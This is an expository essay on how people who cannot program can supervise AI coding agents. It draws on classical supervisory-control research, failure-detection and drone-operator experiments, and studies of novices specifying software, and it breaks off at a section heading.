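# Supervising AI agents on tasks the supervisor cannot perform

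## What did classical supervision assume about the supervisor's own skill?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input between steps. A coding agent is an agent that writes, runs and changes software. Whoever gives an agent a job still has to decide what the job is, check the result, and get it changed if it is wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person directs and watches an automated system and steps in when necessary.

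Classical supervision developed around power stations, aircraft and chemical plants, decades before today's agents. The people watching the machines had mostly done the same work by hand, or had at least trained for it. Supervisors of coding agents may have done neither, because a person who has never written a program can ask for one in ordinary English and get it. Task skill is the ability to do the delegated task without the agent. A novice is a supervisor who lacks task skill, whatever else they know. For example, a tax lawyer who cannot program is a novice when ordering a booking website from a coding agent. A beginning programmer has some of the skill and so is not a novice in this sense. A non-programmer is a novice whose missing skill is programming.

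### Sheridan's five stages

The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with managing people. A boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results in a form the boss can understand. A computer between an operator and a machine does the same two jobs. In a 1984 workshop report, the US National Research Council added that the staff's intelligence determines how closely the boss has to be involved.

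Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired that workshop, divided the supervisor's work into five stages: plan, teach ("instruct" in the 1984 report), monitor, intervene and learn. Suppose a worker looks after a vat in a chemical plant, and an automatic controller heats each batch along a set temperature curve.

Planning means deciding what the controller should do and when it should shut down. To pick the curve and the limits, the worker has to know what the vat can do and what a good batch is. But Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, pointed out that real operators seldom have a precise statement of what they want and typically don't know which outcomes are achievable. They have a sense of better and worse in situations they have thought about, and they work out the rest by comparing the available options.

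Teaching means programming the plan into the controller, so the worker must know which commands it takes and how it will carry them out. Monitoring means watching the normal run and making small adjustments to the settings, which requires knowing, for example, what the temperature should be at minute forty. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control, either to switch tasks or to handle an emergency by hand. In an emergency, the worker must be able to run the vat without the controller. Doing the task by hand after the automation has failed or someone has stopped it is called takeover. Learning means using one run to improve the next plan, and a worker who doesn't know why a batch spoiled can learn little from it.

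The stages form three loops that run at different speeds. Within monitoring, the worker watches, adjusts and watches again at very short intervals. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, since the controller now needs new instructions. Over the longest intervals, the worker uses what they have learned to make the next plan.

Every stage draws on the operator's mental model, their picture of how the process behaves. Sheridan wrote that someone without this understanding can presumably control the process "only by making actual trials and errors". An operator who understands the process can first run the experiment in their head and rule out actions that would fail. With the vat, a failed trial ruins a batch. A supervisor of a coding agent may lose five minutes and have to make another request, so trial and error is much more reasonable, provided the supervisor can tell which trials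 failed.

Not all supervisory control requires this much skill. The simplest case in the National Research Council's report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. The operator can do this without being able to close the doors by hand. Whether a supervisor needs task skill therefore depends on what they have to notice and what they have to do about it.

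For complex systems, though, researchers of the time assumed that the supervisor was skilled, and they built this assumption into their advice on experiments. They advised in their report that anyone studying supervisory control, except in the most basic laboratory work, should use skilled operators or train people until they were equally good. They considered college students adequate for research on perception and simple motor skills, but hardly for research on decisions. One contributor, Stassen, estimated that a typical case required at least 100 to 400 hours of experience, while a very simple monitoring task might take only 10 to 20. The higher figures applied to work in which a person rarely touches the controls but has to understand the system.

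This was sensible advice for people who wanted to know how real control rooms behave. But we can't learn much about untrained supervisors from experiments on the classical pattern, because they excluded such people. The report does give one hint about them. Its contributors expected novice operators to distrust a new system, which they thought mostly appropriate, but they also cited a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators would hand a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

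### Bainbridge's argument

If supervision needs a skilled operator, it matters what happens to that skill once the machine does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She began by observing that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, either call someone more experienced or take over.

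Her argument begins with takeover and the manual skill it requires. Studies of process operators had found that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced operator again. When the output starts to swing, that person will find it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last action. Takeover also normally happens because something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and therefore an operator who is more skilled than average.

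Someone also has to work out what the fault is. Bainbridge argues that operators can devise a strategy for an unfamiliar situation only if they understand the process adequately, and that watching doesn't preserve this understanding. People easily retrieve knowledge they use often, but a monitor hardly uses knowledge of the process. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject one hasn't thought about since passing the exam. More fundamentally, people develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and then finding out whether the action worked, and on most days a monitor doesn't act. She considers classroom teaching a poor substitute because people won't understand or remember much of it without practical exercises.

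Operators also need a more short-lived kind of knowledge, a feel for what the process is doing right now. In manual plants, they built it up by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone monitoring an automated plant who suddenly has to act doesn't have time to do this.

Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, using understanding they had gained before automation. Bainbridge wrote that the plants were "riding on their skills" and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills, because the manual work that taught them was gone.

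Bainbridge doubted that an unskilled person could monitor an automated process and call a more experienced colleague when needed. People cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to do that part, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The experienced colleague may be just as out of practice. Bainbridge's most serious objection was that a monitor needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, which in a complex process takes special training or special displays. If the computer also decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task because, if the plant uses a computer to make up for inadequate human judgement, it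 is unclear what the monitor would base that verdict on.

Some of her remedies change the equipment: alarms, displays that show target values, automatic shut-down where stopping is simple and cheap, and computer support for the operator's decisions. To maintain operators' skill, she recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is clearly unrealistic, practice on a simulator. She recognized that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training has to teach general strategies. Ironically, the most reliable systems may require the most spending on human training because they so rarely need a human to step in.

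It is unclear how much of this applies to a person directing a coding agent. *Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies, and Bainbridge ran no experiment for it. In a 2017 review that reuses her title, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by late 2016 and judged that the problems it raised were still unresolved. Strauch also mentions a direct test of one part of her argument, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one.

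Still, much of Bainbridge's argument depends on processes that can't be paused, such as a vat that keeps heating while the operator thinks. The supervisor of a coding agent can usually stop it and come back later, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. So the swinging output and the missing half hour probably matter little for software that is still under construction, though an agent working on a live system is closer to the vat. Her point that understanding comes from doing the task still applies, because it doesn't depend on speed. The problem is, if anything, worse for novices, because the practice she recommended is a way to maintain skill that her operators already had but were losing, and novices have not yet acquired it.

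### The stages with coding agents

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined what happens to Sheridan's scheme when the automated system is a coding agent. They watched 19 experienced developers each spend about 40 minutes on a task from an ongoing project, using their usual agent and thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers identified seven stages from the diagrams and recordings.

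| Sheridan's stage | Stage with a coding agent | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | Wrote down goals, constraints and criteria for success, often over several rounds with the agent |
| Teach, first instructions | (part of Plan) | Handed over the plan itself, in ordinary language |
| Monitor | Monitor | Followed the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appeared |
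| Monitor | Wait | Left the agent running and did something else |
| Monitor | Review | Read the changed code, ran tests, tried out the feature |
| Intervene, and teach again | Teach | Told the agent in words what to put right |
| Intervene | Manual Fix | Changed the code themselves |
| Learn | Update Assets | Recorded lessons in files that guide the agent on later tasks |

Two of the changes bear on skill. First, teaching a machine used to be a separate skill with its own command language, and that barrier has largely gone. One developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching". This change makes it possible for novices to supervise at all. Second, checking the finished work has become a separate stage, Review. In Sheridan's scheme it was part of monitoring, but people who do something else while an agent runs, such as the participant who watched YouTube, have to catch up afterwards.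 A developer described Review as looking for differences between what they had intended and what they got. Some of these differences arise because a plan never captures everything and the agent guesses the rest.

When the developers found a fault during Review, they either asked the agent again (re-prompting) or fixed the code by hand. They fixed it by hand when the change was small or when they expected more prompting to be a waste of time. They then reviewed the code again, repeating the process until they were satisfied.

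Manual Fix seems to be the least prominent of the seven stages. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussion threads, and in the 30 they used to build their coding scheme, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 concerned Review and only 40 concerned Manual Fix. These counts reflect what people chose to write about in threads picked for being rich in such discussion, so they don't measure how often developers edit by hand. Even if developers rarely do, their reasons for doing it suggest that the ability still matters. Some stepped in when repeated prompting had failed and writing the code themselves was less tiring. Another periodically rewrote one risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". This developer seems to have independently arrived at a practice close to Bainbridge's period of hands-on control in every shift.

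The seven stages describe how experienced supervisors work. The researchers required participants to have at least three years of professional development or of graduate research in a software-heavy field, so that they would have enough experience "to judge agent output critically". The study did not measure whether their supervision worked, and seeing Sheridan's diagram before drawing their own may have influenced what they drew. It is good evidence of how skilled people organise the work, but it does not show what remains of that organisation when the supervisor lacks the skill.

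By definition, a non-programmer cannot do a Manual Fix. If re-prompting fails, they can re-prompt again, give up, or find someone else. They can also do only part of Review. One of the developers would first see how many tests passed, then try the feature by clicking around in it. A non-programmer can click around and can read that all tests passed, but cannot read the code or tell whether the tests covered anything that mattered. In principle, anyone who can write a sentence can do the other stages.

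The supervisor's job seems to be shifting towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) restate Sheridan's five functions for agents and argue that supervisors must rely less on monitoring and more on these other stages, because a person who approves every small action loses the benefit of delegating. In their running example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She sets rules in advance, including when the agent must refer something to her, then inspects the logs and improves the rules.

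The proposal is persuasive in her case, partly because she could answer the letters herself. She knows which journalist to be careful with and what is confidential. Baum and colleagues observe that human staff pick up much of this through training and conversation, but that the person in charge of an agent has to spell it out. A novice may not know that there is anything to spell out. Someone who has never run a database is unlikely to write a rule about backups, and may not think of one even after inspecting the logs. Moving the effort from monitoring to planning spares a supervisor tedious work, but it doesn't obviously relieve them of the work that takes skill.

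### Three meanings of "cannot do the task"

People say that a supervisor "can't do" a task in at least three situations, and takeover looks different in each.

Some supervisors could do the task themselves, only more slowly, such as the head of the research group or a developer who lets an agent write routine code. They have the skill the task requires, so they aren't novices. They lose only time if they take over, and they can also check the agent by doing a sample of the work themselves. But when the process can't be delayed, being too slow amounts to being unable, as with Bainbridge's operator and the fast computer.

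Other people could do the task after training, presumably including most non-programmers. But Stassen's minimum for a typical control task was 100 to 400 hours, and Park and colleagues wanted three years of experience before they would rely on someone's judgement of an agent's code, so these people cannot take over at short notice. Bainbridge's rusty operator is a milder case and would need less retraining. For everyone in this position, it matters a great deal whether supervising an agent also teaches the skill. Bainbridge's argument implies that watching alone will not, though a supervisor who keeps asking for changes and sees their effects gets some of the feedback she thought essential.

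Some people could not do the task at all, because the training is out of their reach or because the task is beyond any human. In Bainbridge's impossible task, for example, a computer makes decisions for which human judgement is inadequate, and a human has to decide which of them to accept. More practice would not help that operator, so any solution would have to rely on something other than the operator's own ability to do the work.

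Skill can vary within a project as well as between people. A shopkeeper with a coding agent might be able to rewrite the website's text unaided, learn to adjust the layout in a few evenings, and never be able to judge how the site stores passwords. The useful question is therefore which parts of supervising a given piece of work require the missing skill. For answering it, the five stages reduce to three abilities.

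Planning means producing a specification that tells the agent what the finished work must do. It covers both planning and teaching in Sheridan's scheme. Checking means telling, during the agent's run or afterward, whether the work meets the specification and whether the specification left out something that matters. Correcting means getting a fault fixed, which for a novice means re-prompting or getting outside help. Sheridan's fifth stage, learning, doesn't need a separate heading because any learning will show up as improvement in planning, checking or correcting.

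## Does it help a monitor to have done the job by hand?

If Bainbridge was right that people come to understand a process by acting on it, someone who has run a machine by hand should notice its failures sooner when they later monitor it. Two psychologists at the University of Illinois tested this with a joystick and a screen in the late 1970s. The US armed forces later faced the same question when they had to decide whether drone operators must first learn to fly an aeroplane.

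### Steering a cursor or watching an autopilot steer it

*The Internal Model*, by Kessel and Wickens, describes an experiment with 18 male students. A cursor had to follow a target that moved around a small screen along a partly predictable path. In the manual condition, the student steered the cursor with a joystick. In the automatic condition, the student only watched while a simulated autopilot steered it with a short delay and a little random error.

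In both conditions the student had to notice when the cursor began to respond differently to the joystick. Normally the joystick set a mixture of the cursor's speed and its acceleration. After a "failure" it set almost only the acceleration, so whoever was steering had to plan much further ahead. The computer introduced a failure only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor would have jumped and revealed the change. A student who noticed the failure pulled a trigger, which returned the cursor to normal. Otherwise the cursor started to recover by itself after six seconds. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four to six failures.

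The students worked in three groups on six consecutive days.

| Group | Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand first | Steered by hand | Watched the autopilot |
| Watching first | Watched the autopilot | Steered by hand |
| Watching throughout | Watched the autopilot | Watched the autopilot |

On days 1 and 4 the students trained, first practising with the normal and the changed cursor and then practising spotting the change. The results come from the other four days. On each of those days the students did 15 trials, less than 40 minutes of steering or watching. In ten of the 15 they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the left hand.

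Kessel and Wickens scored students on both accuracy and speed, because a student who pulls the trigger all the time will catch every failure, and one who waits until they are certain will be right but slow. Their accuracy measure penalised false alarms and ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. They multiplied it by ten and subtracted the average reaction time in seconds, so a student who guessed and took five seconds would score 0, and one who detected failures perfectly and instantly would score 10. They acknowledged that the units were somewhat arbitrary.

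Students who were steering detected the failures much faster and much more accurately than students who were watching. In the second half of the experiment, which matters more for a supervisor, the students who had steered first switched to watching, and they did reliably better than students who had watched without any earlier practice. Familiarity with the laboratory and equipment is unlikely to explain the difference, because the group that watched throughout had it too and did not improve over three days.

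Practice at watching didn't help much with steering either. The students who had watched first were better at detecting failures on their first scored day of steering than the hand-first group was on theirs. The difference had disappeared by the second day and was not statistically significant overall.

The important result here, the effect of hand practice on later watching, comes from comparing about six students with six others. The effect was only narrowly significant by the usual test, which Kessel and Wickens report only for the trials without the second task. Still, the practice was strikingly brief, with one day of training and two short days of steering.

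### Why might hand practice help?

Kessel and Wickens explained their result with what they called an internal model, which is close to Sheridan's mental model. A person with a good internal model knows what the cursor should do next and notices when it does something else. People should build a better model by steering than by watching, because they can try a movement and see what happens. On this reading, the students who steered by hand first still had their model when they moved to the autopilot.

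A rival explanation is that people who steer can also feel their own hand. When the cursor changes, the hand has to work differently, and they may notice this before anything looks wrong on the screen. Kessel and Wickens had favoured this explanation after an earlier study, *The effects of participatory mode and task workload*, in which the same three people did both the steering and the watching. The advantage of steering was only about a fifth as large in that study. People who watched did equally well in both studies, but people who steered did much better if they had never learned to watch. Kessel and Wickens suspected that the three who did both jobs had come to rely on what they saw and neglect what they felt.

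They then tested the bodily explanation directly by comparing a joystick that moved freely with one that pushed back with 520 grams of resistance, according to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection. They expected people to do worse with the free joystick, but the resistance made no difference. This doesn't quite rule out the bodily explanation, because people can still feel where their hand is when nothing pushes against it.

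The transfer result is better evidence against the bodily explanation. People watching the autopilot could feel nothing useful in their hands, yet those who had steered before still did better. Bodily feedback can't easily explain this benefit from earlier steering, though it may explain why it helps to be steering at that moment. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, also reported that monitors with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues than monitors without it, so part of what the students learned by steering was probably what to look at.

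Ephrath and Curry got the opposite result about steering. They had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility, and varied how much of the landing the autopilot handled. The pilots were slower to detect failures in whichever direction they were steering themselves, sideways or up and down, and those were the only failures they missed altogether. Gawron called the research sparse and contradictory. One way to reconcile the results, which Gawron takes from a 1981 paper by Rouse, is that controlling a system helps if it gives the person direct clues to a failure and leaves them enough attention to use those clues. Pilots landing with no visibility probably have little attention to spare.

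I don't think this contradicts the transfer result, however.

Ephrath and Curry's experiment tested whether a monitor should have a hand on the controls while monitoring. It can't show whether the monitor should have learned to use them, because all 15 participants were trained pilots.

Kerstholt and Passenier's study of ship control, also in Gawron's review, used a task closer to office work. They gave 30 maritime students one of two kinds of help with diagnosing faults. Some students had to enter readings from the suspect subsystems, and others received a finished diagnosis from an automatic system. Both groups got the same advice, but the students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the help, the students who had entered the readings worked through new problems more methodically.

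### Do drone operators have to be pilots?

The US Army and Air Force answered this question differently. By 2010, the Army was using non-commissioned officers trained specifically to operate drones, while the Air Force used officers (StrategyPage, 2010). *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force's chief of staff warned in September 2008 that the service was short of drone pilots, and ordered a trial to see whether people without pilot training could master the job.

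The choice makes a large difference to the cost and length of training. *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014) puts the investment in a qualified military pilot at about $1 million. Pilots also needed years of training, then a further course on the particular drone. Operators of the Shadow, a smaller drone, were enlisted personnel with no aviation experience, and their course took ten weeks and cost about $347,000.

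So enlisted operators can do the job, at least with the Shadow, but it is harder to say whether they do it as well as pilots would. Pagan and colleagues cite a finding that the Predator, which pilots operated, had significantly more mishaps involving human factors than the Shadow. They suggest pilots may be at a disadvantage because they rely on sounds and movements they can't hear or feel from the ground. But the two aircraft differ in much more than their operators, so we can't tell from the mishap rates which background is better.

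Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) cites Air Force research that compared people operating the same aircraft. Experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgment as enlisted operators who had never flown. In the same research, 150 to 200 hours of flying were enough for most pilots to learn the Predator's basic manoeuvres and landings, and more experience didn't significantly help.

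### The aviation authority's simulator study

*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared 16 pilots, who had between 73 and 3,000 hours of flying experience, with 16 people who had never flown. Each participant supervised one simulated 40-minute drone flight of about 60 miles. Half had an automatic system that followed the route. The other half set the heading and altitude themselves by clicking buttons on the screen, which Williams called manual control although nobody used a joystick. Half of each group also had engine noise and an audible alarm.

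The drone started out pointing about three degrees to the left of its course and would miss the next waypoint by 0.8 miles unless someone corrected it. Under manual control, every pilot corrected it, but several non-pilots did nothing, even though a box on the screen showed the distance from the planned path. Williams found it hard to believe that they hadn't noticed. Perhaps they saw the number but didn't think of it as something to fix. With the automatic system, pilots and non-pilots did not differ in accuracy, since the system made the corrections.

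Williams also made the engine and the heading control fail, twice each per flight or in some mixture of the two,

 four failures in all. Flying experience made no difference to how people responded to engine failures, which turned the engine reading red. Heading failures were more gradual: the drone drifted off its heading, and the warning came only once it was ten degrees out. Three of the eight pilots without sound reacted before the warning. None of the eight pilots with sound did, and none of the 16 non-pilots.

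This looks like the result Bainbridge would have predicted, but the evidence is weak. If the three early reactions had fallen at random among the 16 people who flew without sound, all three would have been pilots one time in ten. Williams also observed that some people in both groups had noticed the drift and were waiting for the warning with the cursor already over the recovery button, so the groups may have differed in how ready they were to act. Pilots were no better at spotting other aircraft, and one pilot missed an aircraft after zooming in to follow the route more exactly. Williams points out that people who become pilots may differ from other people in personality, so even a solid difference might not come from training.

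### Studies that found no difference

*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared eight student pilots, eight air traffic control students and, as a baseline, eight human factors students. Simulated drones followed a preset route and took pictures along it. Software marked vehicles as threats and was right 80% of the time, and the students had to check its choices. They also had to respond to a status light and to intruding aircraft, shown as a red symbol.

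The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed, workload or awareness of the situation. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) is a journal article that reports the same result.

With only eight people in a group, a study can find no significant difference even when a real one exists. For accuracy, Reynolds calculated a statistical power of 0.46, meaning that a study of this size would have a 46% chance of detecting differences as large as those in the sample if they really existed.

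The student pilots judged 97.5% of the pictures correctly and the human factors students 98%. Scores varied so little within each group that a true gap of more than three or four percentage points, about one picture in 30, would be surprising. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large advantage for pilots on this task. But Reynolds concluded that the students had mostly needed to scan the screen and react quickly, and that their knowledge of aviation played an insignificant part. The two best performers were the only keen computer gamers in the study.

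A larger study, *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*, used a task that called for more judgment. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues recruited 15 professional pilots, 15 private pilots, 15 video game players and 15 people who neither flew nor played. They all watched a recorded cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The researchers paused it at 21 events and each time gave participants 45 seconds to choose one of three responses, such as leaving the drone to handle the problem or flying it by hand. Two experts had agreed on the best answers.

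The professional pilots chose the best answer 15.7 times out of 21 on average, the private pilots 15.2, the gamers 14.8 and the people with neither background 13.5. This order is what we would expect if experience helps, but the differences were not significant. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the true gap between the professionals and the people with neither background could be anywhere from zero to four or five decisions. Four or five bad decisions on one short flight would matter a great deal, so this study doesn't settle whether experience helps. The professionals were significantly more confident than the people with neither background, at 8.6 against 7.0 on a ten-point scale. The gamers were nearly as confident as the professionals, at 8.2.

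One Air Force squadron favoured flight training for drone pilots. Shephard Media's *Manned flight critical to RPA pilots, USAF finds* (2014) describes the 11th Reconnaissance Squadron's comparison of graduates of the new drone-only course with graduates of traditional pilot training. The drone-only trainees needed more check rides, which are test flights with an examiner. A major at the base called a private pilot's licence "a necessary foundation" for the work. The number of check rides measures progress through training, not how well people later supervise a drone, and the two groups had taken entirely different courses. Unlike the simulator studies, though, this comparison involved real trainees on the real aircraft.

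### What differs between the tasks

The base where that major worked taught launch and recovery, the parts of a flight when the operator has the least time to think. Kessel and Wickens's students also had to steer continuously. Wheatcroft and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which both pilots and gamers controlled and landed a simulated drone better than people who were neither. Practice seems to help most clearly in tasks like these, and it doesn't have to be in an aeroplane.

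In the FAA study, people gave a new heading every so often, and experience made a difference only in some respects. In Reynolds's study, the route was already set, and experience made no detectable difference. Manual experience may matter less as the commands become more general, but the results could also differ because of how the faults appeared. Reynolds's intruders and Williams's engine failures were shown in bright red. The drifting heading and the sluggish cursor had no warning, or began before one appeared, and those are the faults that people with experience caught sooner. No study separated the two explanations by changing the commands while keeping the warnings the same.

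People give coding agents very general commands rather than controlling each step. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but if the pattern carries over, a novice should do about as well as a programmer when a failure is obvious, such as an error message or a page that won't load. The novice should do worse when the work gradually departs from what it should be without any visible error. Kessel and Wickens's results also suggest that a few hours of writing code by hand would improve a novice's checking more than the same hours spent watching an agent write it.

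## Can people who cannot program tell an agent what to build?

The supervisor has to say what they want before there is any work to check. Suppose a tax lawyer who cannot program tells a coding agent, "Make me a website where clients can book a meeting with me." The agent will build something, but this request falls far short of a specification.

The request leaves out how long a meeting lasts, how late a client may cancel, and that the lawyer doesn't work on Sundays. It also doesn't cover what happens when two people click on the last free slot in the same second, whether a client can open someone else's booking by changing a number in the web address, or whether a copy of the bookings survives if the server fails.

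### Why a request leaves things out

These gaps have different causes. The lawyer may never have decided on a cancellation rule. Free Sundays seem too obvious to mention. And the lawyer probably doesn't know that simultaneous clicks can cause a double booking, so doesn't know to mention it. Only this last gap comes from a lack of task skill. A lawyer who could program would think of simultaneous clicks, but would still have to choose a cancellation rule and might still forget about Sundays.

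People who write software specifications faced these problems long before coding agents existed. The usual obstacles listed in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) include that experts leave out what they consider common sense, and that clients may describe a solution instead of their problem. *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), a report on drawing out what ship surveyors know, distinguishes "unknown knowns", which the users know and the developers don't, from "unknown unknowns", which neither side realises are missing. Simultaneous clicks needn't be an unknown unknown when the developer is an agent, because the agent has very likely seen the problem in its training data, though it may still not mention it.

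Skilled people also leave out things they know. The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) could name common security flaws in an interview, but they consistently left security out of their first prompts and expected to catch problems in review. So a missing security requirement doesn't prove that someone lacks the skill. Unlike the lawyer, though, the engineers could do the review they were counting on.

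An agent that doesn't ask has to guess. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models guess. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left half of them out of each prompt. The models reliably met 41% of the unstated requirements. The rate was 71% for requirements about the answer's format, but 23% for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather. Newer models presumably guess better than GPT-4o and o3-mini did. Still, this pattern is a problem for the lawyer, because simultaneous clicks and server breakdowns also matter only in certain circumstances.

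### What missing requirements cost

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current agents build software when the client's request is incomplete. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then had to build the software without further contact. It passed only if the software passed every acceptance test.

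Without asking the client any questions, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%. After asking questions, they passed 49% and 39%. With the full requirements from the start, they passed 75% and 71%. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions.

The scores without questions probably make guessing look worse than it is, because the tests require the software to use one particular form for its inputs and outputs, and a real client might have accepted another. The scores after questions probably overstate how well a novice would do. The simulated client could consult the complete requirements, which the lawyer does not have, and another AI system checked its replies before the agent saw them.

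Li and colleagues also looked at when the real clients revealed requirements missing from their first request. On average, 69% of these came out in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. The rest came later, perhaps because some clients discovered what they wanted only as the work went on.

### Describing a program without knowing how to write one

People who know what they want may still be unable to describe it clearly enough for an AI system to build it. Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, tested this in late 2023 with 67 undergraduates who had no programming experience beyond occasional school exercises. The students saw examples of what a small program should produce from given inputs, and described the program in English. OpenAI's Codex model then wrote the code, and the platform tested it, so the students didn't have to judge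 it. They could try again as often as they liked, but the model received each attempt without the earlier ones.

The non-programmers solved 1.4 of their four problems on average. Students who had taken one programming course had solved 2.6 in an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, which used the same model and problems from the same set. When the researchers ran each description 20 more times on another model, the non-programmers' descriptions produced correct code 9% of the time and the beginners' 26%. The non-programmers made more attempts per problem than the beginners, so they weren't giving up early. One submitted 90 descriptions and solved two problems.

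Of the 67, 28 blamed the wording. They were surprised that everyday synonyms didn't work, and they lacked the programming terms that the beginners used. But two of the problems show that vocabulary wasn't the only difficulty. When the task was to count the "&" signs in some text, the non-programmers' descriptions worked 94% of the time and the beginners' 58%, because beginners often made mistakes in specifying how the data was structured. When the task was to add up the numbers at the ends of lines, eleven non-programmers submitted 63 descriptions and none worked. Feldman and Anderson judged that 29 of these contained enough information, so the model was at fault in those cases.

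Much of this no longer applies to current agents, which remember the conversation, run their own code, read the error messages and handle ordinary English far better. The study remains useful because its participants were non-programmers. It is less clear how much of the gap between the groups came from the programming course, since the beginners had chosen to take one and the two studies differed in their tutorials and settings.

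### The Zurich experiment

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) used a newer model and a task closer to current practice. Vibe coding means making software by describing it in ordinary language and judging it by how it runs, without reading the code. The researchers had 100 students from two universities in Zurich build small web applications by chatting with Claude Sonnet 4, on a platform that blurred the code so that the students could not read it.

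Each student had to copy a sample application, add a feature to another, and build a toy application whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. They could explore the samples freely, and a display showed them whether they had tried every feature. They had done so in all but three of the 300 submissions. A grader who didn't know whose work it was then scored each feature.

The students also took three tests. The computer science test had 12 questions in a simplified notation, so that knowing a particular programming language gave no advantage. In the writing test, students explained a technical concept from their studies to an educated outsider in 300 to 450 words. The general reasoning test had 16 puzzles.

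Performance on the applications correlated with computer science scores at r = .39 and with writing scores at r = .29. Squaring these correlations shows that computer science scores account for about 15% of the variation in performance and writing scores for about 8%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

People who reason well might do well at everything, so the researchers controlled for the puzzle scores. The correlation with computer science fell to .28 but remained statistically significant. The correlation with writing fell to .19 and was no longer significant, but its confidence interval runs from just below zero to .39, so writing may well matter. The puzzle test was not very reliable (its internal consistency was .63, and .70 is a common minimum), so both correlations may still partly reflect general reasoning.

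Surprisingly, computer science helped even though nobody could see the code. Practice with AI doesn't explain this, because students who used language models more often did slightly worse, and their computer science scores were no different. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them useful vocabulary. They also cite an analysis of beginners' prompts by Lucchetti and colleagues, which favours the first explanation because the information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical terms did.

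Writing skill may help partly because better writers write better prompts. An expert who knew nothing else about the students rated their prompts, and these ratings correlated with performance at .48. Better writers tended to get higher ratings, and statistically this accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and performance.

These results don't show how the tax lawyer would do, because every participant had taken an introductory computer science course and had already used AI for programming. The first course may bring most of the benefit, in which case people without it would do much worse than the trend suggests. Or the benefit may come from a habit of orderly thinking that a lawyer already has. The correlations also can't show whether teaching someone computer science would improve their results.

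The students also didn't have to decide what the application should do, which is probably the hardest part of planning for a novice. They could see a finished application and had to describe what it did. The lawyer has to decide what the website should do, including in situations they haven't thought of.

### True non-programmers with current tools

There is little evidence on how people with no training plan software with today's agents. *Vibe coding* (2025) analysed videos of people at work and concluded that expertise was essential to vibe coding well, but none of the videos showed a non-programmer. Non-developers in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reported giving the AI less context than professionals did.

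Some non-programmers can tell an agent what to build. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes one who wrote a specification in Romanian for an application to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, then tested it and got its bugs fixed. She had already completed an online course in using AI and made more than 20 other things with Google's tools. One success is little evidence of how often such projects succeed. But the app addressed a problem from her own workplace, which fits the idea that knowing the subject can help a planner a great deal.

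People with training don't necessarily feel able to write a specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students close to graduation, most of whom used AI for programming every day. While 61% believed they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted from an agent, only 39% believed they could describe in writing what a system must do, with verifiable criteria.

### Letting the agent interview the supervisor

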